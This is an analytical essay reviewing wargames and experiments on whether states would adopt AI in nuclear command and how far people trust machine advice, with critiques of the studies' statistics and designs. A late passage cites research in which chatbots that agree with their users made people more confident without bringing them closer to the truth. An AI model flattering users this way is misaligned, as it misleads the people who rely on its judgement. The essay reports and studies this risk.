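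The wording leaves it unclear how many teams wanted machines to decide. "Autonomous" could describe software that launches by itself, or local commanders who act without orders from the capital. "Dead hand orders" might mean something like the Soviet Perimeter system, or sealed instructions like those British prime ministers write for submarine captains. Only the land-grab team clearly chose people over machines, because it named the commanders. The clearest statement pointing toward machines came from a player on a vulnerable team, who wrote in a survey that the weakness had encouraged "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command". The player also thought it had encouraged a return to analogue equipment, which is a much safer response to hackers.

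It is unknown how common such plans were. The researchers wrote that "many teams" turned to predelegation or even automation. In a 2022 essay on the Hoover Institution's website about the war in Ukraine, Schneider wrote that vulnerable teams "often" predelegated authority and "in some cases" relied on automation or AI to launch on warning. Neither account gives a number. At least the four quoted teams made such plans, out of 60 vulnerable teams in the land grab and 49 in the invasion, but the true total could be several times higher.

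More importantly, the researchers did not report how many teams without a vulnerability made similar plans. They had randomly assigned teams to conditions to allow this kind of comparison, and they made it for nuclear alerts and nuclear use. For predelegation and automation, readers have only the reasons players gave. Players did cite the vulnerability, so it probably led some teams to give up control, but the size of this effect is unknown.

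The inequality introduced earlier weighs losing control of the weapons against a wrongful launch. The game's handouts made the danger of losing control very large but contained nothing about the chance of a wrongful launch, because the game included no automated system. Players who chose automation had to imagine the machine, and could imagine one that never made mistakes.

The study therefore supports the claim that cyber vulnerability would make leaders willing to give up control over launch to keep the ability to retaliate. It offers little support for the claim that leaders would overrate AI. Schneider seems to recognize this gap. In her 2026 interview with the Texas National Security Review, she said AI and cyber vulnerability were related but left the relationship for her next paper.

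### An extreme threat and no consequences

Schneider and her colleagues deliberately made the cyber threat much worse than a real one would probably be. They acknowledged that a single exploit could shut down a country's nuclear forces only if its NC3 was highly centralised and had few backups. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave, so the researchers wanted to see whether even a worst case would make a difference.

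This choice strengthens the finding that players did not rush to a nuclear strike, since they would be even less likely to do so over a less severe, ordinary breach. But the exploit probably increased aggression more in the game than it would in life, because a real attacker would have more reason to doubt that it worked. Players probably also felt more pressure to predelegate or automate than a real government would if it had only a partial weakness and several backup radios.

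The handouts also made the safest response difficult. A real state that is worried about its communications can repair them, add new routes or go back to older equipment, and it may have years to do so, but vulnerable teams had up to 50 minutes and had read in their handout that nobody knew how to fix the problem.

The players could choose automation without having to build it, test it or persuade a sceptical general to accept it. Their systems existed only as written plans, so they could not malfunction and cause an accidental launch. Governments would normally decide to automate in peacetime, through budgets and committees, and a cabinet in a crisis could not install a system that did not already exist. The game is therefore better evidence of what frightened leaders might want than of what their governments would build. It is more realistic about predelegation, which a cabinet could order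 within hours.

The lack of an opponent probably affected the results in both directions. A team that announced automatic retaliation could assume that Other State would believe the announcement and back off. A live opponent might have attacked the automated system or copied it. The researchers chose this one-sided design so that every team would face the same situation, which made the four conditions comparable. They were reassured that many players seemed to think beyond a single move, since they wrote conditional plans, such as what they would do if Other State escalated.

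The two countries were also equal in everything except their cyber position. That makes the effect of the handouts easier to see, but it leaves out the states that worry analysts most. Horowitz expects weak states that doubt their second-strike capability to take the greatest risks with AI, and Our State was not weak. Respondents did not play a version with unequal sides, but in the surveys at least 40% thought they would have used more cyber operations in one, whichever side was stronger.

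### Who sat at the table

The players were more experienced than typical volunteers in university experiments. Just over half described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years' experience, and the teams included military officers, diplomats, Silicon Valley technologists and a former head of state. But only 16% called themselves nuclear experts and 15% cyber experts. About 71% were American and 73% were men.

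There is little reason in the data to dismiss the results as the work of amateurs. In the invasion scenario, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the other 49. The numbers are too small to conclude that experts are more dangerous, but there is no sign that experts are more careful. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider said that cyber experts and nuclear experts handle crises very similarly and differ mainly in the details. For example, cyber experts might think to call up reserves to defend networks at home.

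An earlier study gives some further reassurance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us*, Schneider described her analysis of Naval War College games played from 2011 to 2016 with 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders. The opponents, crises and players changed over those years, but the use of cyber operations stayed remarkably consistent.

The players' backgrounds still affected some choices. All 17 teams in Norway and Argentina, where most players were naval officers, put their nuclear forces on alert in the invasion scenario, but only 9 of the 16 online teams did. That gap was larger than the one between teams with and without an exploit. An officer may see an alert as a routine precaution, while a civilian may see it as a threat, so the overall alert rate depends heavily on whom the researchers recruited.

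Group decision-making may also have made nuclear use rarer in the game. An American president might listen to advisers but can order a strike alone, whereas in the game a majority could overrule the head of state. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use the arsenal. Another wanted to use the exploit to disable Other State's second strike and then overwhelm the country with nuclear weapons, but the team refused. In her 2022 essay, Schneider wrote that a minority of players would escalate regardless of their capabilities. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, so colleagues may have stopped some of these players.

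### What wargames can show

A wargame with random assignment can test whether one change in a situation alters what people choose, but it can't measure how often real leaders would make that choice. The 21% is the share of teams that used nuclear weapons in one invented crisis, with one implausibly powerful exploit. Treating it as the chance that a cyber-armed state will start a nuclear war would be a serious misuse of the figure. Schneider has said that the game does not predict the outcome of a particular crisis, and that it is useful for revealing patterns of behaviour and the motives behind them.

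Games have some advantages over surveys. Players spend hours on a problem and have to persuade each other, as advisers in a real crisis would. When Schneider and her colleagues gave people the same scenario as either an online game or a survey, 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the survey respondents. But the researchers mostly saw the finished plans and surveys. Schneider told The Record that her team gets little good data on the conversations at the table, which might show whether a group trusted automation or simply could not think of anything better.

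The hardest problem is knowing how well choices in a game match choices in a real crisis. Players know that nobody will die, which might make them bolder, although their strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons suggests that most took the game seriously. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, accept that this is a concern for all wargames, but argue that for some questions the alternative is no data at all. That is a good reason to run such games, but it does not make their results more accurate.

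Booth and Reddie's own game, Tantalus, addresses one of the gaps in Schneider's design. Its 1,090 players played against each other in 394 games. Each player chose an action, received any threats from other players, and could then back down before acting, so the researchers could see when a threat changed a player's mind.

In Tantalus, threats deterred planned cyberattacks about as well as they deterred conventional attacks, and nuclear threats worked better than cyber threats. Yet players seldom tried to deter cyberattacks, apparently because they thought such attacks were inevitable. Some teams in Schneider's game wanted automatic retaliation as a warning to Other State, but these results suggest that a state might deter an attack on its nuclear command by threatening to retaliate with people still in charge of the decision. The threat would be less convincing if the attacker expected to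 disable the weapons first, a situation Tantalus did not test.

Schneider has continued with a new series of games, described in *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, to test how the structure of an early-warning network and cyber weaknesses in the nuclear weapons platforms themselves affect stability. These games have two moves, but teams get the same response whatever they decide, so players still do not face the consequences of their own choices.

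No such game has yet measured how often a threat to nuclear command leads people to automate, or how reliable they believe the automation would be. The original game would be fairly easy to adapt, because the Hoover Institution publishes its script, handouts and surveys. Researchers could add boxes for predelegation and automation to the form and offer every team the same automated launch system. They could tell some teams that it launches wrongly in 1% of crises and others that it does so in 5%, then ask all the players what error rate they expect under attack. If teams with a vulnerability accepted the system at the 5% error rate more often than other teams did, that would show that fear makes people tolerate more risk. If they also expected a lower error rate than other teams given the same figure, that would show that fear had made them overconfident.

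## Wargames with military AI in the scenario

In the cyberattack game, teams that chose automation had to imagine the automated system themselves. In several other wargames, the organisers described an AI system and asked players to respond to it, switch it on or decide whether to deploy it. Players were generally reluctant to let AI fire weapons on its own, although some would let it keep supplying information in a crisis.

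### A rival with unknown AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for Green State. Its ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear rival. Both Green State and Purple State had a second-strike capability.

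The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, whose briefings differed only in an intelligence estimate. One group learned how Purple State's AI compared with its own. The other knew that Purple State had AI but not how its government and military used it.

The script made Purple State escalate regardless of what the players did. In the second round, its missiles killed four of Green State's military advisers. In the third, a much larger conventional attack hit Green State's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and Purple State threatened to use nuclear weapons.

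The two groups behaved similarly in most respects. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomacy, economic pressure, information campaigns and military moves, or in how forceful their choices were. Later, they did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple State's military network they attacked or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

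The exception was the response to the large attack. Players who knew about Purple State's AI ordered limited strikes, hoping to leave a way out that both its leaders and its algorithms would recognise. Those who did not know chose a significantly stronger conventional response, arguing that "escalating to de-escalate" was the best way to prevent something worse.

Players in both groups worried about how a rival's machines would react. Some feared that Purple State's automated warning system would wrongly classify extra reconnaissance flights as preparations to attack. Others thought that cutting Purple State's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and worsen their advice. CSIS adds that blinding a rival's network might set off a "dead hand" system like the Soviet Perimeter.

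Some players were less worried, because wars are so rare that a trained algorithm would usually attribute reconnaissance flights to a more ordinary cause. That may be true of an algorithm trained on past crises. But designers might deliberately make a nuclear warning system more sensitive, because missing a real attack would be disastrous.

### What 29 players can show

CSIS says its results run counter to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The sample is too small to support much of that conclusion. Suppose the players split into groups of 14 and 15, and about half of them would choose a particular response. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how much it would vary by luck, is:

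*√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/14 + 1/15)) = about 0.19*

A difference normally counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 36 percentage points here. Exact tests, which suit small samples, raise the threshold to roughly 40 points. If 35% of one group and 65% of the other had chosen a military response, CSIS would probably have reported no significant difference. Even if the true gap were 40 points, a study of this size would miss it about four times in ten.

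Average ratings on a scale can reveal somewhat smaller differences than yes-or-no choices can, but the differences would still have to be large. The players also discussed the crisis with others in the same room, so their answers were not fully independent and the effective sample is smaller than 29.

The one significant result also calls for some caution, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI made no difference to any of them, and the six were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would still be about one in four.

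The first round offers some support for it, though. Medium-strength moves made up 60% of the choices in the group that did not know about Purple State's AI, compared with 36% in the other group, and CSIS interprets them as attempts to probe the rival. People plausibly push harder against an opponent whose machines they do not understand. That would matter for nuclear command because the probing could frighten the opponent. But the AI belonged to Purple State, so the players did not decide whether to adopt it.

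### Switching on an untried weapon

In the Hoover Institution's US-China games, the AI belongs to the players' own side. The first series ran from August 2023 to November 2024 with players from government, the military, industry and universities (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) analyses the choices of 214 of these experts in 48 teams.

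The players acted as deputy cabinet officials advising the American president. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and the group's overworked crews could not respond quickly enough. Its commander wanted to switch on a new AI system to coordinate the defences of all its ships. The system had passed every required test, but no one had used it in a crisis.

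Teams could let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a human decided whether to fire, or leave both decisions to humans. They could also restrict when the ships fired. According to the briefing, the group would fight 25–30% more effectively if the AI operated fully autonomously.

Lamparth and colleagues randomly told teams that the system had assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time in tests. At the midpoints of these ranges, the less accurate system would make more than seven times as many errors as the other. They also varied whether the crew had only basic training on the system or had practised under realistic stress. Neither the system's stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended.

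This finding is troubling because better testing can prevent premature adoption only if leaders pay attention to the test results. A less worrying explanation is that teams planning to have humans check every target may reasonably care less about the machine's accuracy. The game could also reliably detect only large effects, because with 24 teams in each group, a difference had to reach about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant.

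Even the better accuracy figure, 99%, was less reassuring than it sounds. In the second half of the game, after three days and "hundreds of incidents", a destroyer using the AI system fires on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. If the system had assessed 300 incidents with 99% accuracy, it would have made three mistakes on average, with about a 5% chance of making none. Not every mistake would lead to shooting, but a team that approved automatic fire because of the 99% figure should have expected some errors within days.

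The organisers included this accident in the script regardless of what the team had recommended, to see how players would handle the aftermath. It is therefore not evidence of how often such a weapon would fail. The players' choices depended on whether China then tried to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan or signalled that it wanted calm.

In autumn 2025, Hoover ran a version of the game in Washington from the Chinese side. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a Vox article, Keating (2026) describes taking part with political staffers and China specialists. They played senior Chinese military leaders advising Xi Jinping on whether to turn on a similar system, which had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

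All the groups required a human to give the final order to fire, and they kept that requirement however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway, killing American troops and bringing the two countries close to war. The players' consistency is encouraging, but the evidence for it is a journalist's account of one event, not a published analysis.

Choosing human control on a form is also much easier than exercising it under pressure. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) cites reports that Israeli officers using Lavender, an AI system that listed targets in Gaza, sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking each one. The reports rely on six unnamed officers and remain largely unverified. Hoover's players never had to approve targets one after another at that speed.

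### AI in nuclear command itself

The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has run the exercise that most closely resembles the decision to adopt AI in nuclear command. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie et al., 2023) describes a project sponsored by the US State Department. The project brought together AI safety researchers and officials from the State Department, the White House and the Pentagon.

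In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. AI's role in nuclear command grew at each stage. It was first built into individual systems, then merged their data, advised on decisions and finally helped choose targets. A rival tried to match and outdo the players' AI, and the players also faced attacks on their decision-support system.

Players trusted human sources more than machine ones. They worried that an enemy might have corrupted the AI's data, especially when everything depended on one merged data stream. They also worried that rivals would skip safety tests to get their own systems working sooner. Some wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Others proposed treating the AI as a demonstration and telling the rival that it was still in development.

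Yet some players were still willing to leave the systems on during a crisis, partly to measure their accuracy. Some were comfortable with testing AI in this way but not with using it. That distinction might not hold in a real emergency, because advisers cannot easily forget a machine's recommendation once they have seen it. A crisis would also be a poor test, because it would supply only a few cases and nobody might know until much later which of the machine's answers had been right.

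The players' trust also depended on what a tool was for. They had few objections to CasX, a fictional algorithm for reducing casualties, but many to DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation. CasX may have deserved more suspicion, because if it underestimated how many people a nuclear strike would kill, it could make the strike look more acceptable to a leader.

The AI researchers questioned whether the systems in the exercise were realistic. The policymakers could not judge this, and tended to distrust systems because they found them hard to understand. Such distrust offers limited protection because it applies to good and bad systems alike. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that it may also fade as officials become more familiar with AI, which could happen without the systems becoming more reliable.

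The organisers asked players about developing and deploying AI for nuclear use, which makes the exercise unusually relevant. However, Wehsener and colleagues reported themes from the discussion and did not measure how much more the players trusted human sources. Rautenbach considers the exercise a good example of what such projects can do, but notes that it was not experimental wargaming, in which organisers change one feature at a time to isolate its effect.

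### Newer games

The think tank has since held another exercise, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, in which participants considered warning, targeting and decision support in four imagined futures, including an AI arms race and a world in which humans kept control. *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) describes the "AI Stability Zone" as a scenario in which states increasingly use AI in nuclear command under a framework of international norms. Participants therefore began their discussion with the extent of AI adoption already set.

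A workshop by the European Leadership Network (2026) came closer to testing how people act on AI advice. Its participants, who included military advisers, used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis that gave them uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. It aimed to explore how human and machine biases affect each other. That question is important, but it arises after a state has decided to adopt such a system.

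Other wargames have used AI as the opponent. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) covers a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run opponent in an Arctic crisis. The organisers wanted to test whether AI could credibly imitate a state, not to evaluate the attachés' decisions. Games in which AI makes all the decisions are even less useful here. They produce data about language models rather than people, as Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*.

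### Why the results differ

| Game | Whose AI, and for what | What the organisers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2023 | A rival's, across its government and military | Whether players knew how capable it was | Similar strategies, but a stronger conventional response when it was unknown |
| Hoover, 2023–24 (Lamparth and colleagues) | The players' own, for defending ships | Accuracy, crew training and China's response | Accuracy and training had no significant effect |
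| Hoover, 2025 (Keating) | The players' own, for defending ships | No comparison reported | All groups kept a human in the loop |
| Wehsener and colleagues, 2023 | The players' own and a rival's, in nuclear command | AI's role grew each round, with no comparison groups | More trust in human sources, but some willingness to leave AI on |

Hoover's AI games seem to contradict its cyberattack game, in which some teams proposed automatic retaliation. The most likely explanation is that by keeping a human in the loop, a team defending ships gave up some speed, while a team whose nuclear command was open to attack might have lost its ability to retaliate.

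Hoover's AI games specified the AI system's accuracy, unlike the cyberattack game, but their scenarios included no threat to nuclear command. Each design covered only one of the two pressures towards premature adoption, overconfidence and cyber vulnerability, so neither could show how they combine.

Hoover's 2023–24 game tested a decision to adopt AI, but for a conventional weapon. No published game about nuclear command appears to have randomly varied the threat to leaders' control, or the AI's error rate, and then let players choose whether to adopt the AI. The claim that fear and overconfidence together would lead states to adopt AI too early therefore appears not to have been tested directly in a wargame.

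Cost is probably part of the reason. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that most of the supposedly analytic wargames it reviewed lacked adequate statistics or comparison groups, and that limited resources usually keep such games small. If a cyber threat raised the share of teams adopting an AI system from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 teams with the threat and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With five people per team, that is 800 players, compared with 580 in the cyberattack game. Testing different error rates as well could require more.

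## Experiments on how far people trust machine advice

Players in the AI wargames usually wanted a person to approve what the machine proposed. This makes an unreliable system safer only if that person notices its errors and is willing to overrule it. Automation bias would weaken this check. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it is better than one's own judgement. A few experiments have measured these mistakes in military decisions, but their results differ on which is the bigger problem.

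### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by checking features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. Some of the features were partly or completely hidden.

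After answering, participants usually received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some read that this adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that the testing was still under way. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. There were only two answers to choose from and the advice was randomly right or wrong, so it would have contradicted participants in only about half the rounds. If they rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they gave way in nearly half of all disagreements. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the algorithm than for the human.

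It is less clear that participants trusted the advice too much. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to defer to an adviser with extensive training, and participants did not know that the advice was no better than a coin toss. Those who did well in practice switched their answers less often after AI advice. People with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

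### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. They combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience with AI into an index from 0 to 1. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores switched after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% in the middle of the index and fell to 16% at the top.

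They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. People who know nothing about AI tend to be wary of it. Those who know a little may feel they understand it before learning where it fails. Experts know when to question it. The pattern resembles Horowitz's three periods of trust, except that it compares people instead of following a technology over time.

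The rise is better supported than the fall. If *x* is a person's score on the index, the model puts the logarithm of the odds of switching at:

*constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²*

This curve peaks at a score of 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The average score was 0.23 and about three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31, so the model's downward slope depends on relatively few people. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the average score. The 16% also seems to describe a perfect score of 1, but the highest score anyone got was 0.86, for which the same equation gives about 19%.

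The differences are also small, and the researchers could not randomly assign people a background in AI, so people who read about AI may differ in other ways from people who don't. The experiment therefore gives some reason to worry about officials who have just started learning about AI, but only weak evidence that making them experts would solve the problem.

### West Point cadets

Results from the public may not apply to soldiers, so Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

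The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0% for the public. But the AI's advice was correct in about half of those rounds. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, the modelled rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether it was a human or an AI, while the young civilians barely distinguished between them. The cadets' result is more encouraging than that of Hoover's ship-defence game, in which an AI system's stated accuracy had no significant effect on what teams recommended.

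The cadets would have missed more than 8% of the machine's errors, because that figure counts only those who gave up a right answer. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the experiment, they were already wrong 23% of the time, and bad advice would have confirmed their mistake. Adding the two groups suggests that cadets would have missed about 31% of the machine's errors. The public scored only 52% in practice, so they would have missed many more.

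Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that both groups reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The aversion figures are probably too high. The cadet results cover 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the same answer.

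As a rough correction, if the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, the AI correctly contradicted them in about 59 rounds, and they accepted its answer in about 29. They would then have refused good advice about half the time when their first answer was wrong.

The researchers suggest that military training made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, almost exactly where the earlier curve predicts the most reliance on AI, although the new index weighted its parts differently. AI background also did not significantly predict who followed bad advice in the new study.

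Other explanations are possible. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had experienced AI's mistakes through ChatGPT. The cadets were also enthusiastic about AI's benefits but, unlike the young civilians, did not on balance think it was more accurate than humans.

### Israeli personnel and airstrikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, studied a more serious decision, whether to approve strikes. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made that decision.

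In an experiment described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

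The result is strong evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's errors, because the experiment compared trust in AI with trust in people, and someone can trust an algorithm less than an intelligence officer and still trust both too much. Soldiers could also approve fewer strikes without being better at picking out the mistaken ones.

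Reports about Lavender in Gaza give a very different picture. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) quotes an intelligence officer who said they felt like only "a stamp of approval". Other sources said an internal assessment had found about one in ten of Lavender's identifications to be wrong. The Israeli military disputes this account and says analysts had to investigate each suggestion independently.

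Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the soldiers' trust in the machine may have mattered less than their orders. An officer can also express scepticism in a survey without delaying military operations.

### A nuclear crisis with a confident machine

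The experiment closest to nuclear command comes from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The experiment put 113 people in a situation similar to Petrov's, in which a machine warned of an attack that the other evidence did not support.

Participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data. Tao had written these assessments to test how people would react.

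After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group's AI was about right all four times. The other group's AI made an obvious mistake, reporting a very high risk in a calm situation. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly safe, but the AI gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched in the last crisis |
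|---|---|
| AI had been right every time | 31.4% |
| AI had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |
| No AI | 8.8% |

These percentages match 11 of 35 people, 4 of 44 and 3 of 34. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the first and last groups about 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real. Its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 41 percentage points.

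Four correct answers were also weak evidence that the AI could be trusted with a nuclear launch decision, since an AI that was wrong half the time would get four in a row right about 6% of the time. Participants could read all the indicators the AI had supposedly used, so they had no need to assume it had information they lacked. More than two-thirds of the group with the reliable AI refused to launch.

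The thesis has serious limits, most of which Tao points out. About 68% of participants had no relevant expertise, only 7% knew much about nuclear security, and the experiment used only one crisis scenario. No group received the same advice from a human expert. Participants might have followed a confident human expert just as readily, in which case the experiment measured deference to any advice rather than automation bias.

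Tao is unsure whether the effect would be larger or smaller in reality. Real leaders would presumably think harder and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under more stress, a real system might combine thousands of indicators that nobody could check in time, and its operators might have years of good experience with it instead of four rounds.

### The Patriot shootdowns

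Trust in automated weapons has contributed to real accidents. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence system killed three people. Patriot has to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, and its automated tracking and identification failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe a complicated series of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated system and got worse because the Army's practice was to default to the automated settings.

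Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare Patriot with Aegis, a US Navy combat system. The Army's procedures leaned towards trusting the machine, while the Navy's leaned towards trusting people. The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian. The crew was under extreme stress and rejected that identification.

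The cases show that both mistakes can kill people, but not how often either happens, because nobody investigates the occasions when an operator correctly trusts or overrules a machine. Patriot is still useful for interpreting the experiments because individual operators did not choose the default settings. A survey of their attitudes to AI could have found healthy scepticism and missed the danger from those settings.

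### Why the results conflict

The experiments used different standards, so their findings could all be correct. The West Point study compared people's choices with the right answer, *Black Box Warfare* compared AI with human advisers, and Tao compared people with and without an AI. Officers may trust AI less than they trust a colleague and still be more likely to make a mistake with the AI than without it.

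The Israeli results support the common claim that high stakes make people wary of machines, but participants in Tao's experiment were more willing to follow the AI even though the stakes were much higher. This is probably because the AI made doing nothing look dangerous too. An Israeli officer who refuses a strike can usually be confident of avoiding civilian deaths from it, but a president who ignores a warning might lose a city, so waiting is not clearly the cautious choice.

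Trust also depends on a machine's past performance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. People seem to stop checking a machine that is almost always right. This is a problem for missile warning, where officials would only want a very accurate system and its rare errors could be catastrophic. In Tao's experiment, though, a single failure made people careful again.

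People also rely on advice more when a task is hard. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the harder rounds raised switching by about 3 percentage points. Those rounds both gave people less time and hid features, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Someone checking a nuclear warning could face both problems and might have no independent way to find the answer.

The way a system presents its advice can raise or lower trust in it. Extra information made Israeli personnel as willing to act on AI intelligence as on human intelligence. According to a reader's summary under Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, this information was three pieces of source data for each target. Such details are useful if they let an officer spot a bad recommendation, but if the underlying data are wrong, they may only make a mistake more convincing.

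Language models create a further problem because they explain their answers fluently. Defense One (2026) describes research on "cognitive surrender", in which people relied on AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. It also cites a Princeton study in which chatbots that tend to agree with their users made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. None of the aircraft experiments tested this danger, since their advisers gave a simple answer and did not adapt it to suit the user. A president who already suspected an attack could be especially vulnerable to an adviser that agreed.

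### Training and design

Tao's results suggest that letting operators see the machine fail during training could be a simple remedy. However, participants faced the final test minutes after the failure, and the effect might fade over years of accurate warnings. The experiment also had no crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading, so the training may have taught people to ignore the machine rather than to recognise bad advice.

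A better exercise would mix correct and incorrect warnings and score operators on both. The West Point results suggest that this matters, because the cadets were more resistant to bad advice but not clearly better at accepting good advice. Instructors would also have to invent failures that operators had not seen, because someone who has practised only with a frozen screen may not recognise a plausible but false picture.

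General education about AI is harder to recommend. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects cause and effect, a short introductory course could make officers who know nothing about AI trust it more than they should. Teaching them about the system they will use, including its known errors, seems safer.

Designers could also ask operators to make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Every participant in the aircraft experiments did this, which may be one reason the cadets resisted bad advice so well. A real warning system would normally show its alarm first, so the experiments may underestimate automation bias. Requiring officers to assess the raw satellite and radar data first would make the human check more independent, but would use up some of the few minutes available.

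More on-screen warnings are a weaker solution. In 2016, Tesla's president tested the company's driver-assistance system and admitted that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls. In December 2023, Tesla updated the software in two million cars to make driver alerts more prominent, but users could ignore the instructions and some of the safety features. American regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that developers should set standards for what users must understand, and that organisations should regularly review their rules for using automated systems.

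Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* goes further, arguing that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct a machine's errors in combat. That is probably true when the person has only the machine's output to go on, but in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people had other information too. Training can make people more willing to doubt a warning, but it cannot give them other information to check it against.

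### From operators to the people who buy

Officials and senior officers, not operators, decide whether a state puts AI into its nuclear command. They decide over months or years, usually from reports and demonstrations. They have time to ask for more evidence, so the aircraft and nuclear experiments are probably a poor guide to how they would behave. These decision-makers also rarely see the machine's individual mistakes, and their budgets or careers may depend on its success.

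Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, comes closer to studying these people, with an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will choose future generals and admirals. Each officer rated their trust in imaginary AI systems with randomly chosen features, such as their accuracy, their purpose and how many civilians died when they were used.

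On a scale from 0 to 1, trust rose from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also preferred AI that did not kill people, left humans some control and was subject to international regulation. Lushenko had expected them to trust AI more if rivals such as China and Russia were using it, but rivals' use was not among the main influences on trust. That is mildly reassuring about arms races, although an officer who distrusts a system might still want to buy it to keep up with rivals.

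The survey suggests that senior officers would listen to evidence about a machine's accuracy. But Lushenko presented that accuracy to them as fact, along with the results of using the system in a war. Real buyers have to judge a developer's claims before anyone knows the results. The hypothetical systems were also for conventional war.

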